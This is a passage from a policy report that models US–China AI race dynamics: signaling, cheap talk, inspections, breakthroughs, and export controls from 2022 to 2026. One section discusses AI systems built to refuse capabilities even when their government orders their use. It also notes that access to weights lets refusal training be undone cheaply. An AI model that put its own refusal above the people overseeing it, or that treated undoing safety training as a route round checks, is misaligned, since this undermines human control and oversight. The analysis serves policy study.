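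*Tying hands* means accepting a penalty for breaking the promise. Public pledges do this if voters or other countries would punish a government that broke them. With a penalty of 12, even an expansionist United States would leave its advantage unused. Because both types make and keep the promise, the rival learns nothing about American aims and its trust does not change. But it can now rely on American restraint, so it no longer needs to attack.

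The promise distinguishes the two types only in a special case. An expansionist government may fear that its rival will catch up if it leaves the advantage unused. If it expects to lose 6 that way, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 15, it would rather fight now, at a loss of 5, than make the promise. The rival can then infer from a refusal to promise that the government is expansionist.

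*Reducible costs* work like a deposit. The United States could place many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This does not depend on American voters punishing a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, which Patell and Guest doubt they would do. It also does not depend on foreign governments keeping their influence over the United States, which may no longer need them. But an expansionist United States might use its new power to take the chips back by force, so the host would have to destroy them as soon as it noticed a US attack on anyone.

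Patell and Guest call the main difficulty the *power shift* problem. A signal has to bind a future government much stronger than the one sending it. A deposit worth 10 to a country today might be worth 1 to it after AI has transformed its economy, while dominance might be worth much more than 10. A government's good behaviour under present constraints may also be weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

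The type shift problem weakens promises further. Suppose a promise has convinced the rival that the United States is security-seeking now, but the United States has a probability p of turning expansionist and exploiting its advantage. The rival's expected loss from leaving the United States alone is 20p, so it holds off only if 20p is at most 5, or p is at most 0.25. With a 10% risk of change in each round, p is 0.19 after two rounds and 0.27 after three, so a promise made three rounds before the breakthrough would not be enough.

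Patell and Guest apply this formula to the case in which both types make the promise and keep it. That seems to be a mistake, because the penalty in that case already deters an expansionist government, so a change from one type to the other would do no harm. A change would do harm only if the new government valued dominance more than its predecessors did, for example at 15 when the penalty is 12. A penalty large enough to bind any likely successor therefore protects better against changes of government than proof of the present government's aims.

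### Measures the United States could take

No single measure available today seems large enough to outweigh the value of dominance, so Patell and Guest propose combining several. Washington could appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. It could have developers write respect for sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. It could also give Congress more control over first strikes.

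The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. An attack by AI systems could fall outside this definition because it might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can limit notice to a few congressional leaders and extend that limit after 180 days.

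Some reassuring moves could also cause alarm. If the Pentagon promised more congressional oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, Beijing might trust American aims more but also conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. The announcement could leave Beijing more or less worried overall.

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it impossible for the United States to exploit its advantage. Developers might build AI systems without the most threatening capabilities, or systems that refuse to use those capabilities even if a government orders it. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would not need to consider American aims.

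Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Even a system that did refuse might contribute to research that led to a weapon, or help build a successor with no such limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its guarantee on to the next, but they warn that this could stop developers from correcting a dangerous system, or lock in badly chosen principles.

Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that would disable important American assets if the United States struck first. The second has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Either device could fail if someone spoofed its sensors. A limit on where a weapon can operate would be easier to trust, because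 the weapon would need to determine only its location, not who had started the war. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

They are more hopeful than this list of obstacles suggests. Reassurance will be very difficult if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to exploit it. But real rivals are likely to doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that it would use the advantage against them. Some may also expect to catch up later, so a promise to them would only have to last until then.

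With the values above, a rival attacks only if the probability of American exploitation is more than 0.25. Suppose it thinks the United States would exploit a decisive advantage with probability 0.7. If it is certain that the United States will gain that advantage, American signals have to reduce 0.7 to 0.25. But if it thinks there is a 0.6 probability that such an advantage is possible, and a 0.7 probability that the United States would then obtain it, the overall probability of exploitation is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.29. A penalty that deterred only a fifth of the expansionist governments that might hold power would reduce this to 0.24, and the rival would not attack.

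This is the best argument for modest measures. It also suggests taking them early, because a promise of restraint has to do more to reassure rivals when the United States seems closer to a decisive advantage.

### When talk helps and when it fails

Private assurances are *cheap talk*, meaning messages that a government loses nothing by sending. Patell and Guest expect them to have little influence when the stakes are high, but think regular diplomacy could help show whether American promises are working and renew those promises as governments change. The formal models give conflicting results on whether cheap talk can prevent a race.

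Baliga and Sjöström find that communication can make restraint believable. In their model of an arms race, a few states will arm whatever happens, and fear of them makes others arm. Suppose the cost of arming ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across states, and a state loses 1.2 if only its rival arms and gains 0.0018, before that cost, if only it arms. Fewer than two states in a thousand would arm against a rival that was certain not to, but without communication the only equilibrium is for every state to arm.

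Now let each state call itself a "Dove" or a "Hawk" before it decides. Baliga and Sjöström construct an equilibrium in which two Hawks both stay unarmed, while a Hawk and a Dove both arm. If both say "Dove", only the states with the lowest costs arm. There are three groups:

- *Very tough* states have the lowest costs. They say "Dove" to keep the other side unarmed, and then arm.
- *Fairly tough* states have slightly higher costs. They say "Hawk".
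- *Normal* states say "Dove" and arm only if the other side says "Hawk".

Surprisingly, the fairly tough states are the ones that say "Hawk." A state that says this will usually face an armed rival, but it will know exactly what that rival is going to do. Fairly tough states value this certainty enough to accept more arms races. Normal states say "Dove" because they would rather take a small risk of being unarmed against an armed rival, and very tough states say it mainly to keep the rival unarmed. Because the fairly tough states identify themselves, the remaining Doves have less to fear from one another, and their mutual fear stops escalating.

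With the numbers above, 8% of states are very tough, 2% are fairly tough and 90% are normal. The probability that two states both stay unarmed is now 0.81, up from zero. If the gain from being the only armed state rises to 0.05, so that 5% of states would arm whatever happens, the probability falls to 0.43. Talk therefore works best when few states would arm whatever happens.

Baliga and Sjöström see similar strategies in history. They suggest the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty. Ronald Reagan took a hawkish line, calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. But these cases only illustrate the model, since other explanations fit them too.

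In their model, talk is useless if both sides are known to be in a prisoner's dilemma. They also say that talk cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore not solve the problem if each side doubted its own sensors more than the other's aims.

Acharya and Ramsay reach a much more pessimistic result. In their model, described earlier, each government has a slightly noisy estimate of how much a country gains by leading alone, and this small uncertainty is enough to make every government accelerate. Even when one government, and only one, can send messages from a finite set, no government ever shows restraint. The payoffs in the table used throughout this report meet the conditions for this result.

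Suppose Washington is the one sending a message. Whatever it plans to do, it wants Beijing to hold back, so it will send whichever message is most likely to persuade Beijing. It will do this whether its reading is just below or just above the level that justifies restraint. Because Beijing cannot tell these cases apart from the message, it has no reason to change its mind, and the original chain of doubt remains.

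Acharya and Ramsay's result for two-way talk is weaker. When each side has two possible messages, their proof that restraint has zero probability applies only if getting ahead of a restrained rival is almost as good as mutual restraint. Getting ahead would have to be worth more than about 0.86, but it is worth 0.5 in the payoff table, so the proof leaves open whether two-way talk could help.

The two models give different results because they assume different kinds of uncertainty. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states are unsure of each other's private costs, and knowing one state's cost doesn't help predict another's. States with different costs also differ in how much they value certainty, which gives some of them a reason to send the less attractive message. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, governments are unsure how valuable it is to lead alone, and that value affects both of them. No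 government in this model has a comparable reason to admit that it plans to accelerate, so the incentive to deceive remains.

The AI competition probably involves both kinds of doubt. Talks may help if Washington is mainly unsure whether Beijing wants dominance. They are less likely to help if each side worries that the other has privately concluded that a lead in AI would be decisive. In that case, evidence that both can check, such as published tests of what advanced systems can do, might help more than assurances. This is because two governments can settle on mutual restraint if they openly know they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back.

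Making it less dangerous to fall behind would also help. If the loss from holding back alone fell from 1 to 0.4, a government would need only a 0.44 probability that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Acharya and Ramsay's argument depends on that figure being above one half, so it would no longer rule out cooperation. They warn against reading their result as a full endorsement of offensive realism. Their assumptions fit the period before the First World War, when the main doubt was about military technology, but not the period before the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the status quo.

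### Inspections as evidence

Verification gives the rival better evidence, so it has less need to rely on promises. Suppose Beijing is holding back if it seeks security and secretly accelerating if it is expansionist. An inspection catches hidden acceleration 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Washington initially sees a 50% chance that Beijing seeks security.

- A clean inspection has probability 0.95 if Beijing is security-seeking and 0.20 if it is expansionist. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, and trust rises to 0.83.
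- An alarm has probability 0.05 if Beijing is security-seeking and 0.80 if it is expansionist. The likelihood ratio is 0.0625, and trust falls to 0.06.

Either result moves Washington's trust well away from the two-thirds threshold, so inspections are far more informative than most of the moves considered so far. But they can also produce false alarms. Even if Beijing held back through ten inspections, there would be a 40% chance of at least one alarm. A single alarm would reduce Washington's trust to 0.36, even if it had reached 0.90. A clean second inspection, with errors independent of the first, would bring it back up to 0.73, so an agreement should specify in advance what happens after an alarm.

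Inspection also changes behaviour. An expansionist Beijing might stop accelerating if it expected inspectors to catch it. Clean results would then be weaker evidence of its aims, but Washington would still get the restraint it wanted. That restraint might end if the inspections did.

The technology for verifying restraint in AI is at an early stage. Patell and Guest, drawing on a 2025 review by Baker and colleagues, divide verification into two claims, both hard to check. One is that the AI systems a rival knows about lack dangerous capabilities, or will not use them. Inspectors would need to examine those systems without learning how to build them. Anyone with access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A model that passed inspection might therefore behave differently a week later, so inspectors would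 need proof that nobody had altered it.

Some researchers propose building mechanisms into AI chips that would limit what anyone could do with the chips, which may eventually help make a government's restraint believable. The designers of one such scheme estimate that the technology might still need several years of development, according to Patell and Guest.

The other claim is that no powerful systems exist that the rival does not know about. Checking it might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a whole country, to rule out secret data centres. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an expansionist Beijing would do its secret work at a site that inspectors never visit. A clean inspection would then raise Washington's trust only from 0.50 to 0.62. Further clean inspections of the declared sites would move it closer to two thirds without reaching it, because inspectors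 would learn nothing about the hidden site. If a register of chips cut that chance to 25%, the first clean inspection would raise trust to 0.71, which is enough for restraint.

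## How breakthroughs and perceived threats shift beliefs

An inspection that correctly finds Beijing is holding back on AI loses much of its value if one side makes a breakthrough a month later. The breakthrough could make advanced AI seem two years away rather than twenty, and restraint may then no longer suit either government.

If a Chinese laboratory released a model much better than anyone in Washington expected, American officials might revise their estimates of China's capability, the time left before AGI, the danger the technology poses to everyone, and Beijing's aims. Like the recruitment drive in the earlier example, the release may be strong evidence of China's capability but almost no evidence of its aims.

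These estimates also affect policy differently. Less time is a reason to speed up, while a greater shared danger is a reason to slow down. A government that combines them into one general sense of threat can't tell which to do in response to the news.

### A race that can end in any round

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, separate most of these estimates in the repeated version of their model, which ends when AGI arrives. Until then, each country collects an interim return from ordinary AI progress in every round. A, B, x and c mean the same as before.

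| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round | varies |
| A, B | Payoffs from building AGI first and second | A − B = 100 |
| x | Chance that a restrained country is still first against an accelerating one | 0.3 |
| c | Loss to both countries if AGI arrives when either is accelerating | 10 |
| C | Interim return if both show restraint | C − F = 2 |
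| F | Interim return from accelerating against a restrained rival | |

In the simplest version, each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Suppose its rival shows restraint. Then, apart from a common factor that does not affect the comparison:

- restraint pays (1 − p)(0.5A + 0.5B) + pC, because each country has an even chance of being first;
- acceleration pays (1 − p)((1 − x)A + xB − c) + pF.

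Restraint is better when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The term (0.5 − x)(A − B) is what a country gains by improving its chance of being first. Subtracting c gives its net gain from accelerating if AGI arrives. The factor (1 − p)/p is the odds that AGI arrives in this round. The right-hand side is the interim returns the country gives up if AGI does not arrive.

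With the example values, the net gain is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Restraint holds if 10 times the odds of arrival is less than 2, meaning odds below 1 to 5. It fails once the chance of arrival per round exceeds 1/6, or about 17%, even though neither country's aims have changed.

### Learning how much time is left

Abraham and colleagues assume complete information, so both countries know the payoffs and the probabilities. They also assume that p never changes. Real governments have to estimate p, and a breakthrough is one of the few pieces of evidence they get. Adding this kind of learning to the RAND model is an illustration, not one of the model's results.

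A *Beta distribution* is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. A government with a Beta(1, 9) estimate is about as sure as if it had seen one success in ten rounds, so it puts the chance of success at 1/10. After another success, its estimate rises to 2/11, or about 0.18. Because the arrival of AGI would end the game, this success must be a lesser breakthrough that the government treats as equally strong evidence of how soon AGI will come.

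An estimate of 0.18 is above the 1/6 threshold, so the government stops holding back after this one breakthrough. A government with a Beta(10, 90) estimate also starts at 0.10, but the same breakthrough raises its estimate only to 0.11, so it continues to hold back. Two governments with identical forecasts can therefore react differently, depending on how much evidence they think they already have.

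Two further rounds without a breakthrough would bring the first government's estimate back down to 0.15. By then its rival may have accelerated too. In the RAND model, both countries bear the full loss c as soon as either of them races, so the danger gives neither a reason to stop if the other carries on. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if two racing countries were more dangerous than one.

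The same breakthrough may also make AI look more dangerous. If it raises c from 10 to 25, the net gain from accelerating falls to −5, and restraint holds no matter how soon AGI might arrive. Even a rise to just over 11 would offset the new estimate of 0.18. Other changes in belief move the threshold as follows.

| What the news suggests | New value | Restraint fails above a chance per round of |
|---|---|---|
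| Nothing new | | 0.17 |
| A restrained country is less likely to be first | x = 0.2 | 0.09 |
| The rival would treat the loser worse | A − B = 150 | 0.09 |
| AGI is somewhat more dangerous | c = 15 | 0.29 |
| AGI is much more dangerous | c = 25 | no limit |

Beliefs about the rival's aims affect B, because the payoff from coming second depends on what the winner does. A government that lost trust in its rival would race at its original estimate of 0.10, even if it still expected the rival to hold back until AGI arrived.

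### How the threat of retaliation changes the result

Countries that can change their pace can also punish each other. Under the grim trigger strategy described earlier, a single act of acceleration leads both countries to accelerate until AGI arrives. If D is the interim return when both accelerate, restraint holds when:

c + (p / (1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is the lasting loss from cheating (a riskier AGI and lower interim returns), and the right side is the short-term gain. Cheating improves a state's odds of being first for only one round, because its rival then accelerates too and the odds return to even.

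If D equals F, an accelerating country earns the same interim return whatever its rival does. With the other values unchanged, restraint then holds until the chance of arrival reaches about 57% per round, compared with 17% before. At an estimated chance of 18%, a country that cheats loses 19 and gains 3.6. A breakthrough that would end restraint between countries that cannot respond to each other might therefore have no effect on restraint between countries that can.

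This result holds only if the rival notices the acceleration. If the chance of arrival is 30% per round, a country that could accelerate secretly for four rounds would gain more than it lost. If a round lasts three months, American intelligence would have less than a year to detect a hidden Chinese programme. The result also requires the two governments to have similar forecasts of arrival. If Washington puts the chance at 18% and Beijing puts it at 60%, the threat of retaliation restrains only Washington.

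### Whether knowing a rival's progress helps

The best-known model of an AI race suggests that openness about progress can make the race more dangerous, even if secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation. Roussel and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who published the model in 2016, found that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes competitors neglect safety and so increases the risk of catastrophe.

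For example, suppose the more capable country always wins a prize worth 100, and acceleration adds 0.15 to a country's capability. A government knows only that its capability is somewhere between 1 below and 1 above its rival's, with every gap equally likely. Accelerating against a restrained rival changes the result only if the government is less than 0.15 behind, which has a probability of 7.5%, so the expected gain is 7.5. If the danger from acceleration is 10, the government holds back.

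If each government learns the exact gap between them, one that is 0.1 behind accelerates, because it can turn a certain loss into a certain win. One that is 0.5 behind can't catch up, so it has no reason to try. Learning the gap therefore starts a race that wouldn't otherwise have happened, but only between countries that are nearly level.

If the danger is 5 instead of 10, the result reverses. Governments that do not know the gap accelerate, because 7.5 is more than 5, and learning the gap would stop most of them from accelerating. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager as showing that changing what competitors know can promote cooperation. The example suggests that this finding and the earlier one need not conflict, because the effect of information depends on what governments would have done without it.

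The kind of information governments share also matters. News that a rival is close behind can start a race, while convincing evidence that the technology is dangerous raises c for everyone. A government could publish its safety findings without revealing how far ahead it is, but the same test results often reveal both.

### When one country pulls ahead

In the RAND model, the two countries are equals. Roussel and colleagues allow one to lead, so their model is more useful for studying a breakthrough by only one side. Each country chooses once between pausing work on superintelligence and racing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a country wins by racing, there is a 15% chance that humans lose control of its system, in which case both countries lose K. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary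 widely.

Each country's chance of winning depends on the capability gap and on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. When W is 1, meaning the loser gets nothing, and σ is 0.2, the thresholds are as follows.

| | Level countries | Leader with a gap of 0.2 | Laggard with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both choose the same pace | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Pauses if the rival pauses, when K is at least | 0.76 | 0 | 1.57 |
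| Pauses even if the rival races, when K is at least | 2.16 | 0.70 | 3.63 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good (K = 1). While they are level, each would pause if it were sure the other would too. After a breakthrough puts one ahead by 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing government races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%, which outweighs the added risk.

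If the breakthrough also convinces both governments that K is 1.6, the laggard will pause if the leader does. A mutual pause is then the only stable outcome. As in the RAND model, a breakthrough can increase restraint if it changes beliefs about danger enough. But the laggard needs more convincing than the leader and has more reason to suspect the leader is exaggerating the danger.

Roussel and colleagues also find that certainty encourages racing. When the countries are level, halving σ to 0.1 raises the K needed for a mutual pause from 0.76 to 1.59. They interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. This seems to misread their formula, in which the two countries' chances of winning always sum to one, so one of them always succeeds. In effect, σ measures how much luck decides the race. A breakthrough that shows everyone which method works would reduce the role of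 luck, but the model does not include the belief that nobody may ever succeed.

They argue that governments' estimates of K are rising and that a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the creation of national safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government's estimate has passed the threshold for a pause. President Trump also revoked the Biden order in January 2025.

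### When fear of a breakthrough could lead to war

A laggard that cannot catch up has another option, which is to attack before the leader's advantage arrives. The three beliefs about a decisive strategic advantage that Patell and Guest identify, used in an earlier example, determine when such a preventive attack is better than doing nothing:

P(possible) × P(rival gets it) × P(rival abuses it) × loss from abuse > cost of war

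Each probability assumes that the preceding condition is met. As before, the loss from abuse is 20 and the loss from war is 5. Suppose Beijing puts the first two probabilities at 0.5 and the probability of American abuse at 0.7. The expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 20 = 3.5, so Beijing does not attack. If an American breakthrough raises the first two probabilities to 0.7, the expected loss rises to 6.9, which is more than the loss from war, so Beijing attacks even though its view of American aims has not changed. To prevent the attack, Washington would have to bring Beijing's estimate of the probability of abuse below about 0.51.

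Experts disagree sharply about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider it most likely, and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors among those who consider it least likely. Those who take the risk seriously argue that a small lead in AI could quickly grow into a large one. A government that expected its rival to threaten its survival might accept even a risk of nuclear war. Better information might not prevent war, because it would not remove the power shift problem described earlier. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large shift in power can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other.

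A country would have a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it could reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest say this would require meeting many demanding technical conditions, so even an astonishing new model might not make such an advantage much more likely.

An attack might also fail. If bombing data centres had only an even chance of preventing the advantage, the expected benefit in the example would fall from 6.9 to 3.4, and Beijing would again hold back. Patell and Guest note that, instead of waiting or attacking, a frightened government might develop its own AI more recklessly. Since it would lose far less this way than by going to war, this seems the more likely response to all but the most extreme threats.

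### Reactions from AlphaGo to Mythos

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. A program that plays a board game demonstrates capability but gives hardly any evidence of shared danger, so the RAND model would predict acceleration. The timing fits that prediction, but a national plan takes a long time to prepare, and China had economic reasons to want one anyway. Chinese military researchers' view, mentioned earlier, that AlphaGo reflected American state power is clearer evidence.

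In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models and appeared to have cost much less to train. Within days, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry and urged companies to focus on winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that discovers its lead has vanished must fear catastrophe more before it will pause, which roughly matches his reaction. Trump also said that cheaper methods would be good for the United States, so he was treating the release partly as news about technology that American companies could use too, and only partly as news about China.

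Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding flaws in computer defences to release publicly. It was the first of these systems to come with a warning from its own developer. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports that China's state media were sceptical at first but then wrote of its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". A Russian broadcaster called it worse than a nuclear bomb. The Trump administration abandoned its hands-off approach to regulation and considered ordering developers to submit new models for government vetting. Yet in the same month the treasury secretary told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would be "game over" if America did not win in AI.

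The American reaction is closer to a third option than to pure restraint or pure acceleration. In this option, which Roussel and colleagues leave for future work, a state puts more effort into safety while continuing to develop the technology. Roussel and colleagues expect this to be rational only under quite specific conditions. Governments may find it more attractive than this suggests, because it lets them respond to the danger without giving up the race.

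Mythos also shows why a breakthrough may fail to convince a rival of the danger. According to the same article, Chinese discussion of AI, including Mythos, can reflect a suspicion that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how the technology develops. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, in turn calls China's stated concerns performative. If Beijing thinks an American company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should not change its estimate of c.

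Beijing can still see that American models have improved. In the RAND example, it would raise the chance of arrival to 0.18, leave c at 10 and accelerate. If it had believed a warning and raised c to 25, it would have held back. Low trust can therefore lead a government to dismiss the part of the news that would have encouraged restraint, as well as to doubt its rival's aims.

The two sides seem to differ on what they are competing for, which gives some reason for optimism. The same article reports that some Americans in the technology industry expect whoever first builds a self-improving model to gain an enormous strategic advantage, while Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth. If Beijing put A − B at 40 instead of 100, its net gain from accelerating would be −2, and no breakthrough that changed only the time left would end its restraint. But Xi Jinping has called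 AI "epoch-defining", so Chinese leaders may value being first more highly than the experts do.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, immediately. It cited discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

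The findings are evidence of what unreleased American models can do, which is normally one of the hardest things for Beijing to observe. They are also evidence of how soon others could do the same. Suppose Chinese analysts first think there is a 20% chance that such discoveries are easy for a leading laboratory. If they are easy, each leading laboratory has a 60% chance of making them within a year, and if they are not, it has a 10% chance. If the only two laboratories that tried both succeeded, the probability that the discoveries are easy rises to 90%. The chance that a comparable third laboratory would succeed within a year rises from 20% to 55%. The true change should be smaller, because the American companies use similar methods and Chinese models are some months behind.

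Washington has to make the same estimate about China. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities had used Chinese models to help find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. This is evidence that Chinese models are useful for work related to finding weaknesses in the mathematics of widely used encryption, though it is not the same achievement.

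It is less clear whether the findings should make governments more cautious. A loss of control over AI would also harm the country that built it, but a country that knows about a weakness in encryption can protect its own systems and exploit everyone else's. In the RAND model, such knowledge increases the winner's advantage, A − B, more than the shared danger, c, and so favours acceleration. The advantage should shrink as other countries adopt post-quantum standards, but it would not disappear, because governments can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA said that America's adversaries are already doing this.

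The public warning is some evidence of American aims. A government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have a reason to keep quiet, since a warning prompts everyone to switch to safer encryption. But it would also have a reason to speak, because it could hardly upgrade thousands of American networks in secret. If a security-seeking Washington would issue the warning with probability 0.8 and an expansionist one with probability 0.4, the warning raises Beijing's trust from 0.50 to 0.67. Withholding the methods is much weaker evidence, because either type of government would want to keep them from criminals and rivals. Beijing also knows that the NSA breaks codes as well as making them, and that the agency learned of the weaknesses before other governments were warned.

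American officials tried to calm the public while insisting that the United States stay ahead. On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. They also reaffirmed the administration's commitment to American leadership in what it calls "super intelligence", and said they expected adversaries to use such capabilities too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to commercial leadership and national security.

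CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's English-language service, reported the American warnings in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). A news story like this is poor evidence of how officials in Beijing revised their estimates. They may also have good reason to hide any change, since visibly rushing to replace Chinese encryption would reveal which systems they considered vulnerable.

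Washington's next steps may be harder for Beijing to interpret than the warning. CBINEWS's *Anthropic与OpenAI确认密码学风险* (2026), a Chinese account of the affair, relays a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA was considering broad limits on AI research into cryptography. Researchers doing sensitive work might need security clearances and might have to submit important findings to the agency first. Google had reportedly stopped most of its cryptographic research in November, and OpenAI had paused some of its work at the NSA's request.

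A Chinese analyst could see these pauses as restraint, because American companies were giving up research that might have extended their lead, or as a codebreaking agency taking control of a new weapon. Clearances and compulsory reporting fit both interpretations, so their likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. They would be better evidence of restraint if Washington also told other governments which algorithms to replace, because a government that planned to exploit the weaknesses would be much less willing to do that.

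## The record of American and Chinese moves, 2022 to 2026

The cryptography warning of December 2026 followed four years of American and Chinese moves that were just as hard to interpret. The two governments cut off each other's supplies, published plans, held talks and issued short statements, but neither announced that it was slowing its own AI laboratories to reassure the other. Most of these moves left the pace of a government's own laboratories unchanged, so few of them are well described as either restraint or acceleration.

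### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. The department justified the rules on military and human rights grounds, citing weapons design and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set a broader goal. He said staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

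An export control slows the rival without slowing the country that imposes it. An expansionist United States would want one to pull ahead. A security-seeking United States might want one too, to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons or to gain enough of a lead that its own laboratories had time to be careful. The rule was therefore weak evidence of American aims. How Washington used its lead would be better evidence, but Washington did little that points either way. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests but did not require anyone to slow down.

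Beijing read the controls as an attempt at domination. The day after the announcement, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. Some American experts described the policy just as starkly. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that it amounted to strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". Beijing could have reached its conclusion without misreading the rule, as long as it thought that a merely cautious government would not have gone so far.

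Washington then changed the controls many times.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Blocks chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips need, and blacklists 140 more organisations | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2023 rule | Tighter |
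| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announces sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee | Looser |
| November 2026 | Tightens access again, including to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres | Tighter |

The first of the 2025 relaxations gave little away, by the US government's own account. In July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States was not selling China its best chips, or even its third best, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. An expansionist government would gladly make such a concession, so it is weak evidence of restraint. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip.

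The United States gave up more in the H200 decision, which was probably the closest it came in these four years to a concession that hurt its own position. But officials may not have seen the sales as a sacrifice if they approved them partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

China's response to the H200 offer is also ambiguous. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying there had been "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China building its own chips. If Beijing wanted to accelerate above all else, it would have bought every H200 it could get, so the lack of orders is some evidence against the most alarming view of China. But a government preparing for a long race might give up computing power now so that Washington could not cut it off later. A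 security-seeking government that had experienced the changes in the table would have the same reason to avoid depending on American chips.

### Chinese countermeasures

Beijing's first large response came in May 2023, when it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. In July it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and supplied mainly by China. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its controls, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States.

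Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called the Micron decision economic coercion. Chinese officials said the metal controls targeted no particular country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, described them as only the start of China's countermeasures. Their timing also suggests retaliation. However, an expansionist government can retaliate too, so the controls don't show that China's aims are defensive. A ban on gallium exports is also weak evidence of whether China would slow its AI laboratories if the United States slowed its own.

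The United States and China disagreed about who had started an exchange of trade restrictions in autumn 2025. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. On 9 October China announced new licensing rules for rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The rules covered even some goods made abroad and required case-by-case review where the end use was advanced chips or AI with military potential. Trump called the move surprising because relations had been good for six months. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China had pointed a bazooka at the supply chains of the free world. The Chinese commerce ministry replied that the United States had introduced a string of restrictions in the weeks after trade talks in Madrid.

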